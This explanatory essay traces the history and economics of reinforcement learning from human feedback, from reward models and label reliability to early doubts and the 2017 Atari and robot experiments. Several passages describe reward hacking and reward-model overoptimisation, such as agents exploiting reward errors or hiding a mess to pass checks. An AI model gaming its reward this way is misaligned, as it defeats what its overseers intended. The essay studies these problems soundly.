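# Why early verdicts on the impracticality of learning from human feedback proved wrong

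## What is learning from human feedback, and how is the cost of a judgment measured?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a method of training an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People choose the better of several sample outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to two groups that independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011; the name RLHF appeared about ten years later. The method has since become a standard stage in training large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. An obvious practical doubt about the method is its price, because training needs a great many judgments, and people take time to make them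 and must be paid.

### From reward functions to comparisons

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent (a program that acts) observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. The reward function determines the reward for each action in each situation, and the policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) apply these terms to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: the prompt is the situation, the response is the action, and the policy is the model's probability of giving each possible response.

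A video game has a score that can serve as the reward function, but most tasks have no such measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The robot's reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is not clear how to define "clean" in those terms. A rough approximation can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent collects a high reward without doing what its designer wanted. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that gathered intermediate rewards and never reached the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Writing a reward function for text is no easier. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert considers it effectively impossible to capture complex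 human values in a single reward function.

People could instead demonstrate the behaviour they want, but this fails when they cannot perform it themselves, as with a robot that has many joints and a body unlike a human's. They could also watch the agent and give every reward themselves, but Christiano and colleagues called that "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

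Comparing outputs asks less of people because, as Lambert notes, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Comparisons are also more reliable than ratings from 1 to 10, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tried in an earlier version of their work on *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Two good labellers would often use the scale differently. When scores bunched around 7 and 8, quality checks could miss careless labellers, and labellers' standards drifted as the model's outputs changed during training.

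### Collecting, fitting and training

The work begins with collecting comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. Ziegler and colleagues showed four outputs at a time, since a labeller who has read the prompt can judge several responses with little extra effort.

The next step fits a reward model to these choices. For language tasks this is usually a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. Nobody tells the model what the number should be. It has to find scores that make the observed choices likely, and the usual link between scores and choices is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two outputs have scores s₁ and s₂, the probability that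 a person prefers output 1 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)))

If the reward model gives one summary a score of 3 and another a score of 1, the predicted chance that a person picks the first is e³ / (e³ + e¹), which is about 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or 88%. Scores of 13 and 11 would also give 88%, because only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this method to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

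Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. If the labeller picks the first summary, which the model gave an 88% chance, the penalty is 0.13. If they pick the second, it is 2.13, and training moves the two scores closer together. Labellers sometimes make mistakes even when one output is plainly better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which would lower the 88% to 84%.

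In the last step, the policy produces new outputs, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Most implementations also subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. They measure this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far apart two sets of probabilities are. When Ziegler and colleagues left the penalty out, their model produced strings of disconnected words that the reward model scored highly. After this step, developers can collect comparisons on the improved outputs and repeat the process.

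The saving comes from that last step, which involves no people. Once trained, the reward model can score as many outputs as the developer has computing power to generate. Some newer methods work differently, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, as Liu and colleagues describe.

### Three measures of cost

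The price of a label is the time one comparison takes multiplied by the labeller's hourly wage. At $15 an hour and one minute per comparison, a label costs 25 cents. The full cost is higher because, as Ziegler and colleagues point out, finding good workers also means paying for test questions and throwing away the answers of people who fail them. They add that in a short project these extras can easily cost more than the labels used. Lambert puts the cost of a small contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, and says much of the early material is likely to go to waste.

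The cost per useful judgment spreads the price of a label over the outputs that the reward model goes on to score:

c = (t × w) / (A × r)

Here t is the time per label, w is the wage, A is the number of outputs scored in training for each label, and r is the reliability of the labels, from 0 for guesswork to 1 for perfection. In one run, Ziegler and colleagues collected 5,000 comparisons and used the resulting reward model over 2 million training episodes, each with one response to score, so A = 2,000,000 / 5,000 = 400. At the invented price of 25 cents per label, and with perfect labels, each scored output would cost about a sixteenth of a cent in human time. The formula does not apply to DPO, which has no counterpart to A because no reward model scores fresh outputs.

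The cost per result is the total human cost of reaching a stated level of performance on a stated task. Unlike the other two measures, it depends on what the training achieved.

### What a fallible label is worth

Labellers often disagree, and their rate of agreement gives an estimate of r. Suppose each labeller picks the truly better of two outputs with probability p, and one labeller's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

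a = p² + (1 − p)²

and a little algebra turns this into

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)²

The right-hand side is the share of a perfect label's value that a fallible label has. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers comparing summaries agreed with one another 73% of the time, so r = 2 × 0.73 − 1 = 0.46, which corresponds to each researcher being right about 84% of the time. With A at 400, the 25-cent label then costs about 0.14 cents per scored output. This estimate is rough because the reported margin of 4 points either way on the 73% puts r anywhere from 0.38 to 0.54.

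When people are right 84% of the time, each of their labels is worth less than half a perfect one, because errors blur the difference between good and bad predictors. Diochnos (2026) shows in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that if a share η of labels is wrong at random, a predictor that is truly wrong in a share R of cases will disagree with the labels in η + R(1 − 2η) of them. If η is 16%, a perfect predictor disagrees with the labels 16% of the time, and one that is wrong in 10% of cases disagrees about 23% of the time, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to about 7. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller gap takes about 2.2 times as many labels (1 / 0.46).

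This is the logic behind a theorem of Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, set out by Diochnos, in which the number of examples sufficient for learning grows as 1 / (1 − 2η)². The same factor appears in two other settings. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, found that the number of paid workers needed per question scales as one over the crowd's average value of (2p − 1)². Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, bounded the shortfall of a policy trained on preference labels for language models by a quantity proportional to 1 / ((1 − 2η)√n), where n is the number of labels. Keeping that bound fixed as η changes again requires labels in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2η)².

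The shortcut from agreement to reliability is only as good as its assumptions, and real labelling breaks all of them to some degree.

Labellers differ in skill. Karger and colleagues consider a crowd in which some workers are always right and the rest guess. If the two groups are the same size, two random workers agree 62.5% of the time and the shortcut gives r = 0.25. The crowd's true average of (2p − 1)² is 0.5, so a buyer who can work out which workers to trust gets twice the value estimated from raw agreement.

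Shared mistakes have the opposite effect and are more dangerous. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some of their labellers judged accuracy quickly by checking summaries for copied sentences, and so rewarded copying. Labellers who take the same shortcut agree with each other, so their shared error makes the labels look more reliable. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training labellers closely and tracking how often they agreed with the researchers, which was 77% of the time. Agreement with the researchers is better evidence than agreement among labellers, because the researchers know what the task is for.

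Error rates also vary with the item. Some pairs are hard to separate, and some differences are matters of taste with no right answer. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives estimated noise rates for two public sets of human preference data, 3.6% for HelpSteer and 39% for HH-RLHF. If that noise were uniform random error, r would be about 0.86 for HelpSteer and 0.05 for HH-RLHF. The second figure is hard to take literally, but it shows how poorly a reliability figure from one dataset applies to another.

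The formula 2a − 1 holds only for a choice between two outputs. Ziegler and colleagues had labellers choose the best of four, and the labellers agreed with one another 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, where guessing would give 25%. For those figures, the two-way formula gives a negative reliability, which makes no sense. If errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, the corresponding formula is (4a − 1) / 3, which gives r = 0.17 for the first task and 0.28 for the second.

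### Why a low cost per judgment can mislead

A developer can halve c without improving anything by training for 4 million episodes instead of 2 million on the same 5,000 comparisons, which doubles A. Sometimes the extra training helps. In a test with an artificial reward, Ziegler and colleagues found that 2 million episodes left their policy well short of the best achievable, and that more training largely closed the gap. But the reward model only approximates human preference, and a policy trained against it for long enough will exploit its errors.

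Stiennon and colleagues measured this by optimising a series of policies to different degrees against one reward model and asking people to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse while the predicted score kept improving, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, named the effect and fitted curves to it. The effect persists with newer techniques, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

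How far a policy can safely go depends on how many comparisons stand behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, with a much larger model standing in for the human judge. The true gain from training grew roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use up. Once K passes log M, more drift brings no further gain and risks doing harm. More labels raise that ceiling, though slowly. By this rule, and leaving constants aside, going from 5,000 comparisons to 10,000 lifts the greatest possible gain by about 4%.

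Past the ceiling, c keeps falling while the outputs stay the same or get worse. Cost per result does not have this flaw, because a run that misses the stated level has not produced the result, whatever it cost. At the hypothetical price of 25 cents a label, the 5,000 comparisons in the illustration would cost $1,250, and they produced a model whose text people preferred to the untuned model's 86% of the time. Doubling the episodes changes neither number unless people like the new outputs better.

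People also have to judge the system's performance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises checking a finished system against human judgments held out of training, since a high reward-model score is not enough. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of labellers who trained it, because the model may have learned their habits along with their preferences. Cost per result is also hard to compare between studies. The 86% refers to one writing task and one baseline, so the cost of reaching 86% on summaries, or against a stronger baseline, would measure something different.

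## Who called it impractical, and on what grounds?

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, recalled in 2023 that most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. Many people in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, thought so too. As he remembered it, their reasons were mundane, so they took little interest in the deeper problems that worried him, such as how people could judge actions whose consequences are hard to evaluate.

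This is thin evidence of what the field believed. Christiano was writing six years or more after the conversations, he named none of the doubters, and the people who talked to him were not a random sample. He was also defending his work on RLHF against critics who thought it had done more harm than good, and the work would seem more valuable if people had doubted beforehand that it was practical. His original plan for the first experiments does support him. When he joined OpenAI in 2017, he considered using computer-generated feedback to show that a practical amount was enough, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. The original plan makes most sense if people doubted that a practical amount of feedback would be enough, but we know of it only from the same account, so it is not independent confirmation.

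Documents from the time give the reasoning that the recollection leaves out. Many came from people trying to make the method work, and Christiano himself contributed to several.

### Labels that fit only one system

Christiano explained one source of the expense in *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the website Arbital. The essay is undated, but it proposes work that he and his colleagues did in 2017, so it was almost certainly written before then. In image classification, he notes, researchers can label a set of pictures once and train many models on it. Feedback on a system's own outputs is harder to reuse. If a question-answering system can produce a vast range of answers, scores for its answers are of little use in training another system, which will answer differently. Even within a single training run, the system's answers change as it learns, and people have to score the new ones. Reuse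 is harder still when a system acts in a complex environment, because its actions shape the situations it meets, and a different system would meet different ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model needs 10,000 labels and a laboratory trains 20 models. If the models can all use the same labels, the laboratory pays for 10,000. If each model needs its own, it pays for 200,000, and if each model changes enough during training to need five fresh sets, it pays for a million.

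Human-written answers would be reusable, but Christiano thought them a poor substitute. Training on them usually treats every answer unlike the human one as equally worthless. It also pushes the system to answer as a person would, even when it could do better another way or should admit that it does not know.

He considered the expense a "serious obstacle" to research at the time, and possibly a lasting one. In the same essay he proposed that developers could reduce it by training an evaluator to predict people's ratings and using it to train the system, asking people only about the most informative cases, and combining the feedback with ordinary labelled data. He also saw an advantage in comparisons over scores, because scores need constant readjustment as a system improves, while people can go on choosing the better of two answers. He suspected that getting the evaluator to work well would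 be challenging, but he was optimistic about the research overall.

### More decisions than anyone can watch

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, discussed the shortage of human time under the name "scalable oversight". Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The best measure of the robot's work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result closely for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible. These checks only roughly track what the user wants, and a robot can pass them by hiding the mess under a rug.

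They suggested studying the problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes but has to perform well in all of them. One approach was to train a model to predict the missing rewards, which they thought might be "eminently feasible" because many existing algorithms already fitted something similar. They proposed starting with simple control tasks in which the agent sees its reward in a random 10% of episodes, then moving to Atari video games and harder tasks such as robot locomotion. They wrote that a person could supply the rewards directly in those harder tasks if learning needed little enough data, but in mid-2016 they did not know whether it would.

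They saw more problems with having people check an agent's risky actions before it takes them. A learning agent has to explore, and it may try too many actions for people to check or act too fast for people to judge. To limit the checks, the agent would have to recognise which actions were dangerous enough to ask about. It would also need something safe to do while it waited for an answer.

Christiano told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that was funding his research, in an interview that a good evaluation might take several hours for a decision the machine made in one second (Davey, *Supervising AI Growth*, October 2016). At three hours per decision, the person would need 10,800 times as long as the machine. Christiano again thought it would be enough for people to judge only the most informative decisions.

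Christiano also argued that once a system understands the world better than its evaluators do, they cannot trust their own judgment of what it did, however long they spend. Someone who has not mastered chess, for example, may criticise a computer's move and realise only later that it was right. He proposed that people use other AI systems to help them evaluate such a system.

The closest match in print to the opinion he later recalled is his own. In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues wrote that having people give every reward themselves would be "prohibitively expensive", and that practical training would require cutting the amount of feedback by several orders of magnitude. If an agent needs 1,000 hours of experience and someone watches all of it, that takes 25 weeks of full-time work, or $15,000 at $15 an hour, for one training run on one task. They made the same objection to some earlier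 systems that learned only while a trainer was giving feedback, which looked infeasible for Atari games because an agent needs thousands of hours of play to become good. These remarks come from the opening pages of a paper that presents a method that needs less human feedback, so they apply only to using people directly as the reward.

### The cost of waiting for rare mistakes

A month later, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, estimated how much human time a stricter kind of oversight would take. They wanted an agent to learn an Atari game without making a single catastrophic mistake, even at the start of training. In their scheme, a person watches every action the agent proposes and blocks the catastrophic ones. Meanwhile, a second model, the Blocker, learns to imitate the person's decisions. The person has to keep watching until the Blocker is reliable enough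 to take over.

That time is the average time it takes to process one observation, t, multiplied by the number of observations. People are slow, and Saunders and colleagues put the lower limit on t at about a tenth of a second, so any large saving has to come from showing the person fewer observations. But the Blocker cannot learn to recognise catastrophes without seeing a good number of them, and most of what an agent does is safe. If the Blocker needs N examples of catastrophes, and the person sees ρ observations for every catastrophe, the total time is

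C = t × ρ × N

In Pong, a table-tennis game, Saunders and colleagues counted it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle went near the bottom of the screen. The person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and 120 catastrophes were enough to train the Blocker. The person's total time was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120, or about 15,900 seconds, a little over four hours.

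It was this low only because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to stay away, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent this well behaved, the total would have been 0.8 × 100,000 × 120, or 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days of nonstop watching, or 333 eight-hour working days, to teach one very simple rule. Even at a tenth of a second per observation, it would have taken about two weeks without a break.

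The formula implies that a better-behaved agent takes more human labor to oversee. Saunders and colleagues point out that faster-learning agents can increase that labor, because they soon stop making the mistakes the Blocker has to learn from.

Faster learning would help in games where the person mostly waits for the agent to get somewhere new. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the algorithms of the day might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and that watching them would take a person at least a year. At the 0.8 seconds per observation measured in Pong, it would take about two and a half years without a break. In Road Runner, another of their test games, the catastrophes they chose occurred at the start, and they expected the labour to rise by orders of magnitude if a person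 had to keep watching until the agent reached the second level.

Saunders and colleagues concluded that their implementation would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to more varied environments such as Minecraft. This conclusion applies only to their implementation, because the estimates assume that a person looks at every frame and that the Blocker must never miss a catastrophe. They also listed ways to reduce each part of the human labor required. A Blocker that learned from fewer examples would reduce N, and an agent that sought out catastrophes early in training would reduce ρ. The person could also take breaks while the agent was far from danger, although whatever decided when to call the person back would have to catch every new kind of catastrophe.

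### Cheap ratings of doubtful quality

Researchers in machine translation tended to see human ratings as the cheaper option. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) compared ratings with the human-written translations on which such systems normally train. A bilingual reader can rate a translation much more quickly than write one, and a platform such as Facebook can get ratings from its users for free. Nguyen and colleagues also used the phrase "prohibitively expensive", a month after Christiano and colleagues, but applied it to the stronger forms of feedback that ratings would replace.

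One worry was the quality of human ratings. Different people give the same translation different scores, and non-experts may be consistently harsher or kinder than experts. Nguyen and colleagues examined 7,200 sentences, each rated by several people, and found that a translation with an average score of 50 could easily get anything between 20 and 80 from one person. They added this kind of noise to simulated ratings and found that their training method handled it well. They used simulation to avoid a "full, costly user study", so even cheap ratings were too expensive for a first experiment. Their German-to-English training set alone had 167,000 sentences, each of which would have needed at least one human rating.

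Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, tried to improve a translation system with ratings from real eBay users and got no significant gain. The users had given 148,000 star ratings to 69,412 product titles machine-translated from English into Spanish. To find out why the ratings hadn't helped, Kreutzer and colleagues asked three bilingual experts to rate 1,000 of the titles again. The experts' ratings did not correlate with the users' (−0.05, where 0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect match). For example, users gave the translated title of a packet of bean seeds the lowest possible rating, while the experts gave it 4.66 out of 5. The experts also hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.12 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

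Kreutzer and colleagues could not tell what the users had been rating. The stars might reflect the product, its photograph or the user's satisfaction with the purchase, and some users might have given false ratings on purpose. The labels were almost free, but their reliability r was also close to zero, and dividing by it wipes out the saving in cost per useful judgment. The same company had a better source of feedback in its search logs. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers could measure how many of the title's words matched the search. The same paper reports that training on about 164,000 such records improved the translations, so its negative verdict applies to star ratings from casual users rather than to all human feedback.

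A month later Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, followed up the suspicion that unreliable ratings were to blame. They also wrote that the number of ratings people can give in a reasonable time is "tiny" next to the millions of sentences that translation systems train on. They therefore trained a model to predict the ratings, and ratings of only 800 translations were enough for a clear improvement on the standard automatic test of translation quality.

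The raters were university students fluent in German and English. Sixteen rated translations from 1 to 5, and 14 chose the better of two. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between raters was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. Correcting for each person's habit of scoring high or low raised agreement on ratings to 0.28, and also keeping only the eight most self-consistent raters raised it to 0.51. Ziegler and colleagues moved away from ratings partly because labellers used the scale differently, but here a simple correction dealt with some of that problem, which complicates the case for comparisons. People were more consistent with their own earlier answers when comparing than when rating, which may favour comparisons, but with so few raters the difference could have been chance.

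Designers of dialogue systems faced a similar problem. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) concerns systems that help users complete tasks. These systems typically receive a large reward when a conversation succeeds and a small penalty for every turn. Researchers in a laboratory can give the user a task and check whether the system completed it. But they do not know a real user's goal, so they have to ask whether the conversation succeeded, and the answers are sometimes wrong. Simulated users are costly to build and only roughly resemble real ones. The paper's system asks for feedback only when it would be useful, and uses a statistical model that allows for errors in the answers.

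### The limits of a trainer's patience

In interactive training, a person gives feedback to a robot or game-playing agent while it acts. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* reported that, by January 2017, traditional reinforcement-learning algorithms had "yielded limited success" when people supplied the reward. It attributed this more to the algorithms than to the expense of human time. Researchers had responded with new algorithms designed for learning from people, but many of these assumed that feedback does not depend on how the learner is currently behaving. Experiments showed that it does. A trainer may praise a clumsy attempt early on and expect more later, which a fixed reward function would not do.

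The researchers designed an algorithm that allowed for this and used it to teach five behaviours to a small robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. Saunders and colleagues assumed that a person needs at least a tenth of a second to process one observation, and the robot makes three decisions in that time. A trainer therefore cannot consider each decision separately, but can reward the robot for a stretch of behaviour.

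Human attention was the other constraint. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that expecting human teachers to pay constant attention "can be simply unrealistic". It tests advice given mainly early in training, mainly late, or at regular intervals. It also lets people slow the game to a speed they can follow, and has the computer repeat their last feedback while the same advice still applies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (2020) still restricts how often the trainer may step in, to reflect a person's limited patience. It also cites evidence that inconsistent advice can make an agent learn worse than it would alone.

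### What the reviewers complained about

NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, published three reviews of the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, and none objected to the cost of labels. If researchers widely thought human feedback too expensive, the objection might be expected to appear there. One reviewer recommended acceptance and noted approvingly that the method needed "relatively little human interaction". Another called it a trivial extension of earlier methods. The third found it "rather incremental", and found it suspicious that agents trained on simulated comparisons sometimes beat agents trained on the true reward.

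The reviewers' silence on cost is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper they were reviewing reported a few hours of human time per task, so any of them who had thought the method too expensive had just read an answer to that objection. Two of the three also knew the earlier research on learning from preferences well enough to call the paper a small step beyond it, and people that familiar with the method were probably less sceptical of it than most.

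Three years later the conference, by then renamed NeurIPS, published four reviews of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), by Stiennon and colleagues. Lack of novelty was again a leading complaint. One reviewer objected that the system was out of reach for many researchers, because training the largest model against human preferences had taken 320 GPU-days (equivalent to one specialised processor running for 320 days). Another noted that the fine-tuning took a long time. The human labour drew little criticism. The reviewer who objected to the computing requirements estimated that the team had collected at least 64,000 human judgments, and counted the dataset among the paper's main contributions.

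One reviewer came close to asking whether the labels were worth paying for, saying there would be "no point" in using human feedback if training on ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary, gave similar results. Another reviewer dismissed the team's close contact with its labellers as no real contribution, although the team relied on that contact to keep the labels reliable.

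An informal, undated note on the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues sounds more like the doubters Christiano remembered. Its author's first reaction had been "Ugh", because relying on human feedback seemed a step backwards from systems that learn by themselves and recalled the hundreds of years of human labour spent labelling datasets by hand. The author had since come round to the method, but still thought a thousand pieces of feedback per task "sounds like a lot". This is one person's reaction, recorded after they had changed their mind, but it suggests why such doubts rarely reached print. A researcher who finds an approach unappealing can work on something else without writing down why.

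### Five different claims

Each of these authors objected to something specific about learning from human feedback, and none wrote that it was impractical in general. Their objections fall into five types.

| Claim | Reasoning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Too many labels | Training involves far more decisions than people have time to judge | Amodei and colleagues; Christiano and colleagues; Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler |
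| Labels not reusable | Feedback on one system's outputs does not fit the next system, or the same system later in training | Christiano, on Arbital |
| Rare events | People must watch long stretches of safe behaviour to see enough failures | Saunders and colleagues |
| Noisy labellers | People disagree, misjudge or respond to the wrong thing | Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues; Nguyen and colleagues |
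| Tasks people cannot judge | The system understands the task better than its evaluators do | Christiano, in Davey |

The warnings about a trainer's limited attention and patience belong with the claim that the method needs too many labels, because those limits are why one person can supply so few.

Each claim would take a different discovery to overturn. A model that can generalise from a small sample of judgments overcomes the objection that too many labels are needed, even if each label stays as expensive as before. But it doesn't solve the reuse problem if it is accurate only for outputs like those it learned from. It also does little about rare events, which a small random sample will probably miss. If one observation in 100,000 is a catastrophe, a person who checks 10,000 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing even one.

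When labellers are noisy, buying more labels makes up for independent errors but not for shared ones, such as when a product's photograph sways shoppers in the same direction. If people cannot tell a good decision from a bad one at all, cheaper labels do not help, because the labels carry no information about which decision was better.

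## How did the 2017 experiments make a few hours of human time enough?

The Atari agents that Christiano and colleagues trained played for 50 million steps, or about 926 hours at the games' normal speed. People spent about five hours judging less than 1% of that play, in clips so short that each answer took a few seconds. A reward model scored everything the agents did.

### Three processes at once

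The experiments ran three processes at the same time. In the first, the agent played while a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted its policy to earn higher scores from the current reward model. The second took pairs of clips from that play and sent them to a person to compare. The third kept refitting the reward model to the answers and passed each new version back to the agent. The agent could therefore keep practising between answers, and people always had its recent behaviour to judge.

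Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The labeller could pick either clip, call a tie, or press "can't tell", in which case the system discarded the comparison. The reward model scored every step in both clips, and the two totals went into the Bradley–Terry formula. The labels compared whole clips, so the model had to infer which moments had decided each choice.

The assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time limited how much a slip could affect the model. Suppose the model predicts a 99.9% chance that a person will pick the left clip, but the person hits the wrong key. Without the assumption, the penalty for that label is 6.9, and training would change the scores a lot to fit the mistake. With the assumption, every answer has a predicted chance of at least 5%, so the penalty cannot exceed about 3.

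The system trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and used them to choose which clips people would compare. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had all three models predict the answer to each, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions differed most. The reasoning was that the models would improve little from an answer they all already predicted. The system also collected more comparisons early on. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained agent, and the rate of comparisons fell as training continued.

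### What people achieved

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated-robot tasks, such as walking, swimming and balancing a pendulum, and on seven Atari games. Each already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure its progress. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen, because the agent could have learned the reward by reading it.

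Most of the labellers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They got a one- or two-sentence description of each task and were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen". They had to play each Atari game for five minutes before comparing clips from it. They took three to five seconds per answer on average, so the 700 comparisons for a robot task took between 35 minutes and an hour, and the 5,500 for an Atari game took about five hours.

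On the robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to train an agent that performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. To measure how good the human labels were, the researchers also trained agents on perfect labels computed from the true reward. Depending on the task, a human label was 50% to 100% as useful as a perfect one, which would put the reliability r between 0.5 and 1. For the four-legged "Ant", human labels worked better than perfect ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

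The Atari games were harder. On Breakout and Space Invaders, even with perfect labels, the agent never matched one trained on the true reward, though it improved a good deal. Agents trained on human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer perfect labels. In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid of blocks, the agent trained on human labels never learned to clear the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to judge. In the racing game Enduro, however, the agent trained on human labels beat the one trained on the true reward. An agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so the true reward gives it little to learn from, but the labellers favoured any progress towards overtaking.

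The results for single games, such as the failure on Qbert and the success on Enduro, are less certain than the overall pattern across 15 tasks. Each curve for human labels comes from one run, whereas the others average three or five, and reinforcement learning results can vary considerably between runs. An author also did the labelling for two of the eight robot tasks because time was short.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright, a task for which no reward function existed. It needed 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. The authors gave this feedback themselves, so these three cases show what an expert can teach in about an hour. The evidence about untrained labellers comes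 from the standard tasks.

### Which parts mattered

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using perfect labels to save human time. Performance was poor when all the labels came from the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so its rallies repeated the same movements endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early labels, and the agent pursued that part. Christiano had warned in his Arbital essay that feedback goes out of date as a system learns, and this happened within a single training run.

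Using clips also required far fewer comparisons than single frames would have for the same result. Longer clips gave the model more information per clip but less per frame. People needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length, the time they took to judge a clip grew in proportion to its length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true.

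Choosing questions by disagreement was the disappointing part of the design, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. It was also the part closest to a hope Christiano had twice written about before 2017, that people could be asked to judge only the most informative decisions. The researchers called their version a crude approximation because they really wanted to estimate how much each answer would improve the agent.

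### Where the saving came from

Each Atari comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons covered 275,000 steps, about 1/180 of the agent's 50 million. The clips came to about five hours of footage, and the labellers took roughly that long, so they worked at about the speed of the game. Nearly all the saving, compared with a person watching all the play, therefore came from the reward model. Christiano and colleagues put the reduction higher, at roughly three orders of magnitude. The size of the reduction depends on whether one counts steps shown or comparisons made, since the agent took about 9,000 steps for every comparison.

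Short clips made each comparison much faster than in earlier research on preferences. In 2012 and 2014, Riad Akrour and colleagues learned rewards from human comparisons of whole trajectories, meaning complete attempts at a task. The 2017 experiments used about 100 times as many comparisons but less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long. This somewhat overstates the gain, because comparing whole trajectories gives the model more information than comparing two-second clips. The 2017 tasks were also far harder. Akrour and colleagues worked with small problems and robots with four degrees of freedom, and they chose by hand the features the reward could depend on. The 2017 agents controlled robots with dozens of degrees of freedom or learned from the pixels of a game.

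### A bill of about $61

Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of an Atari run in a footnote. Five thousand labels took about five hours, which comes to $36 at the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, or 0.7 cents a label. The computer cost about $700 a month to rent and training took about a day, so they put computing at $25.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" concluded that further savings in labels would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost a comparable amount. Of the $61 total, $36 went to labels and $25 to computing. Halving the number of labels would save $18, or 30% of the total, and cutting them by nine-tenths would save $32. A technique that saved labels by training for twice as long would save at most $11, because it would add $25 in computing.

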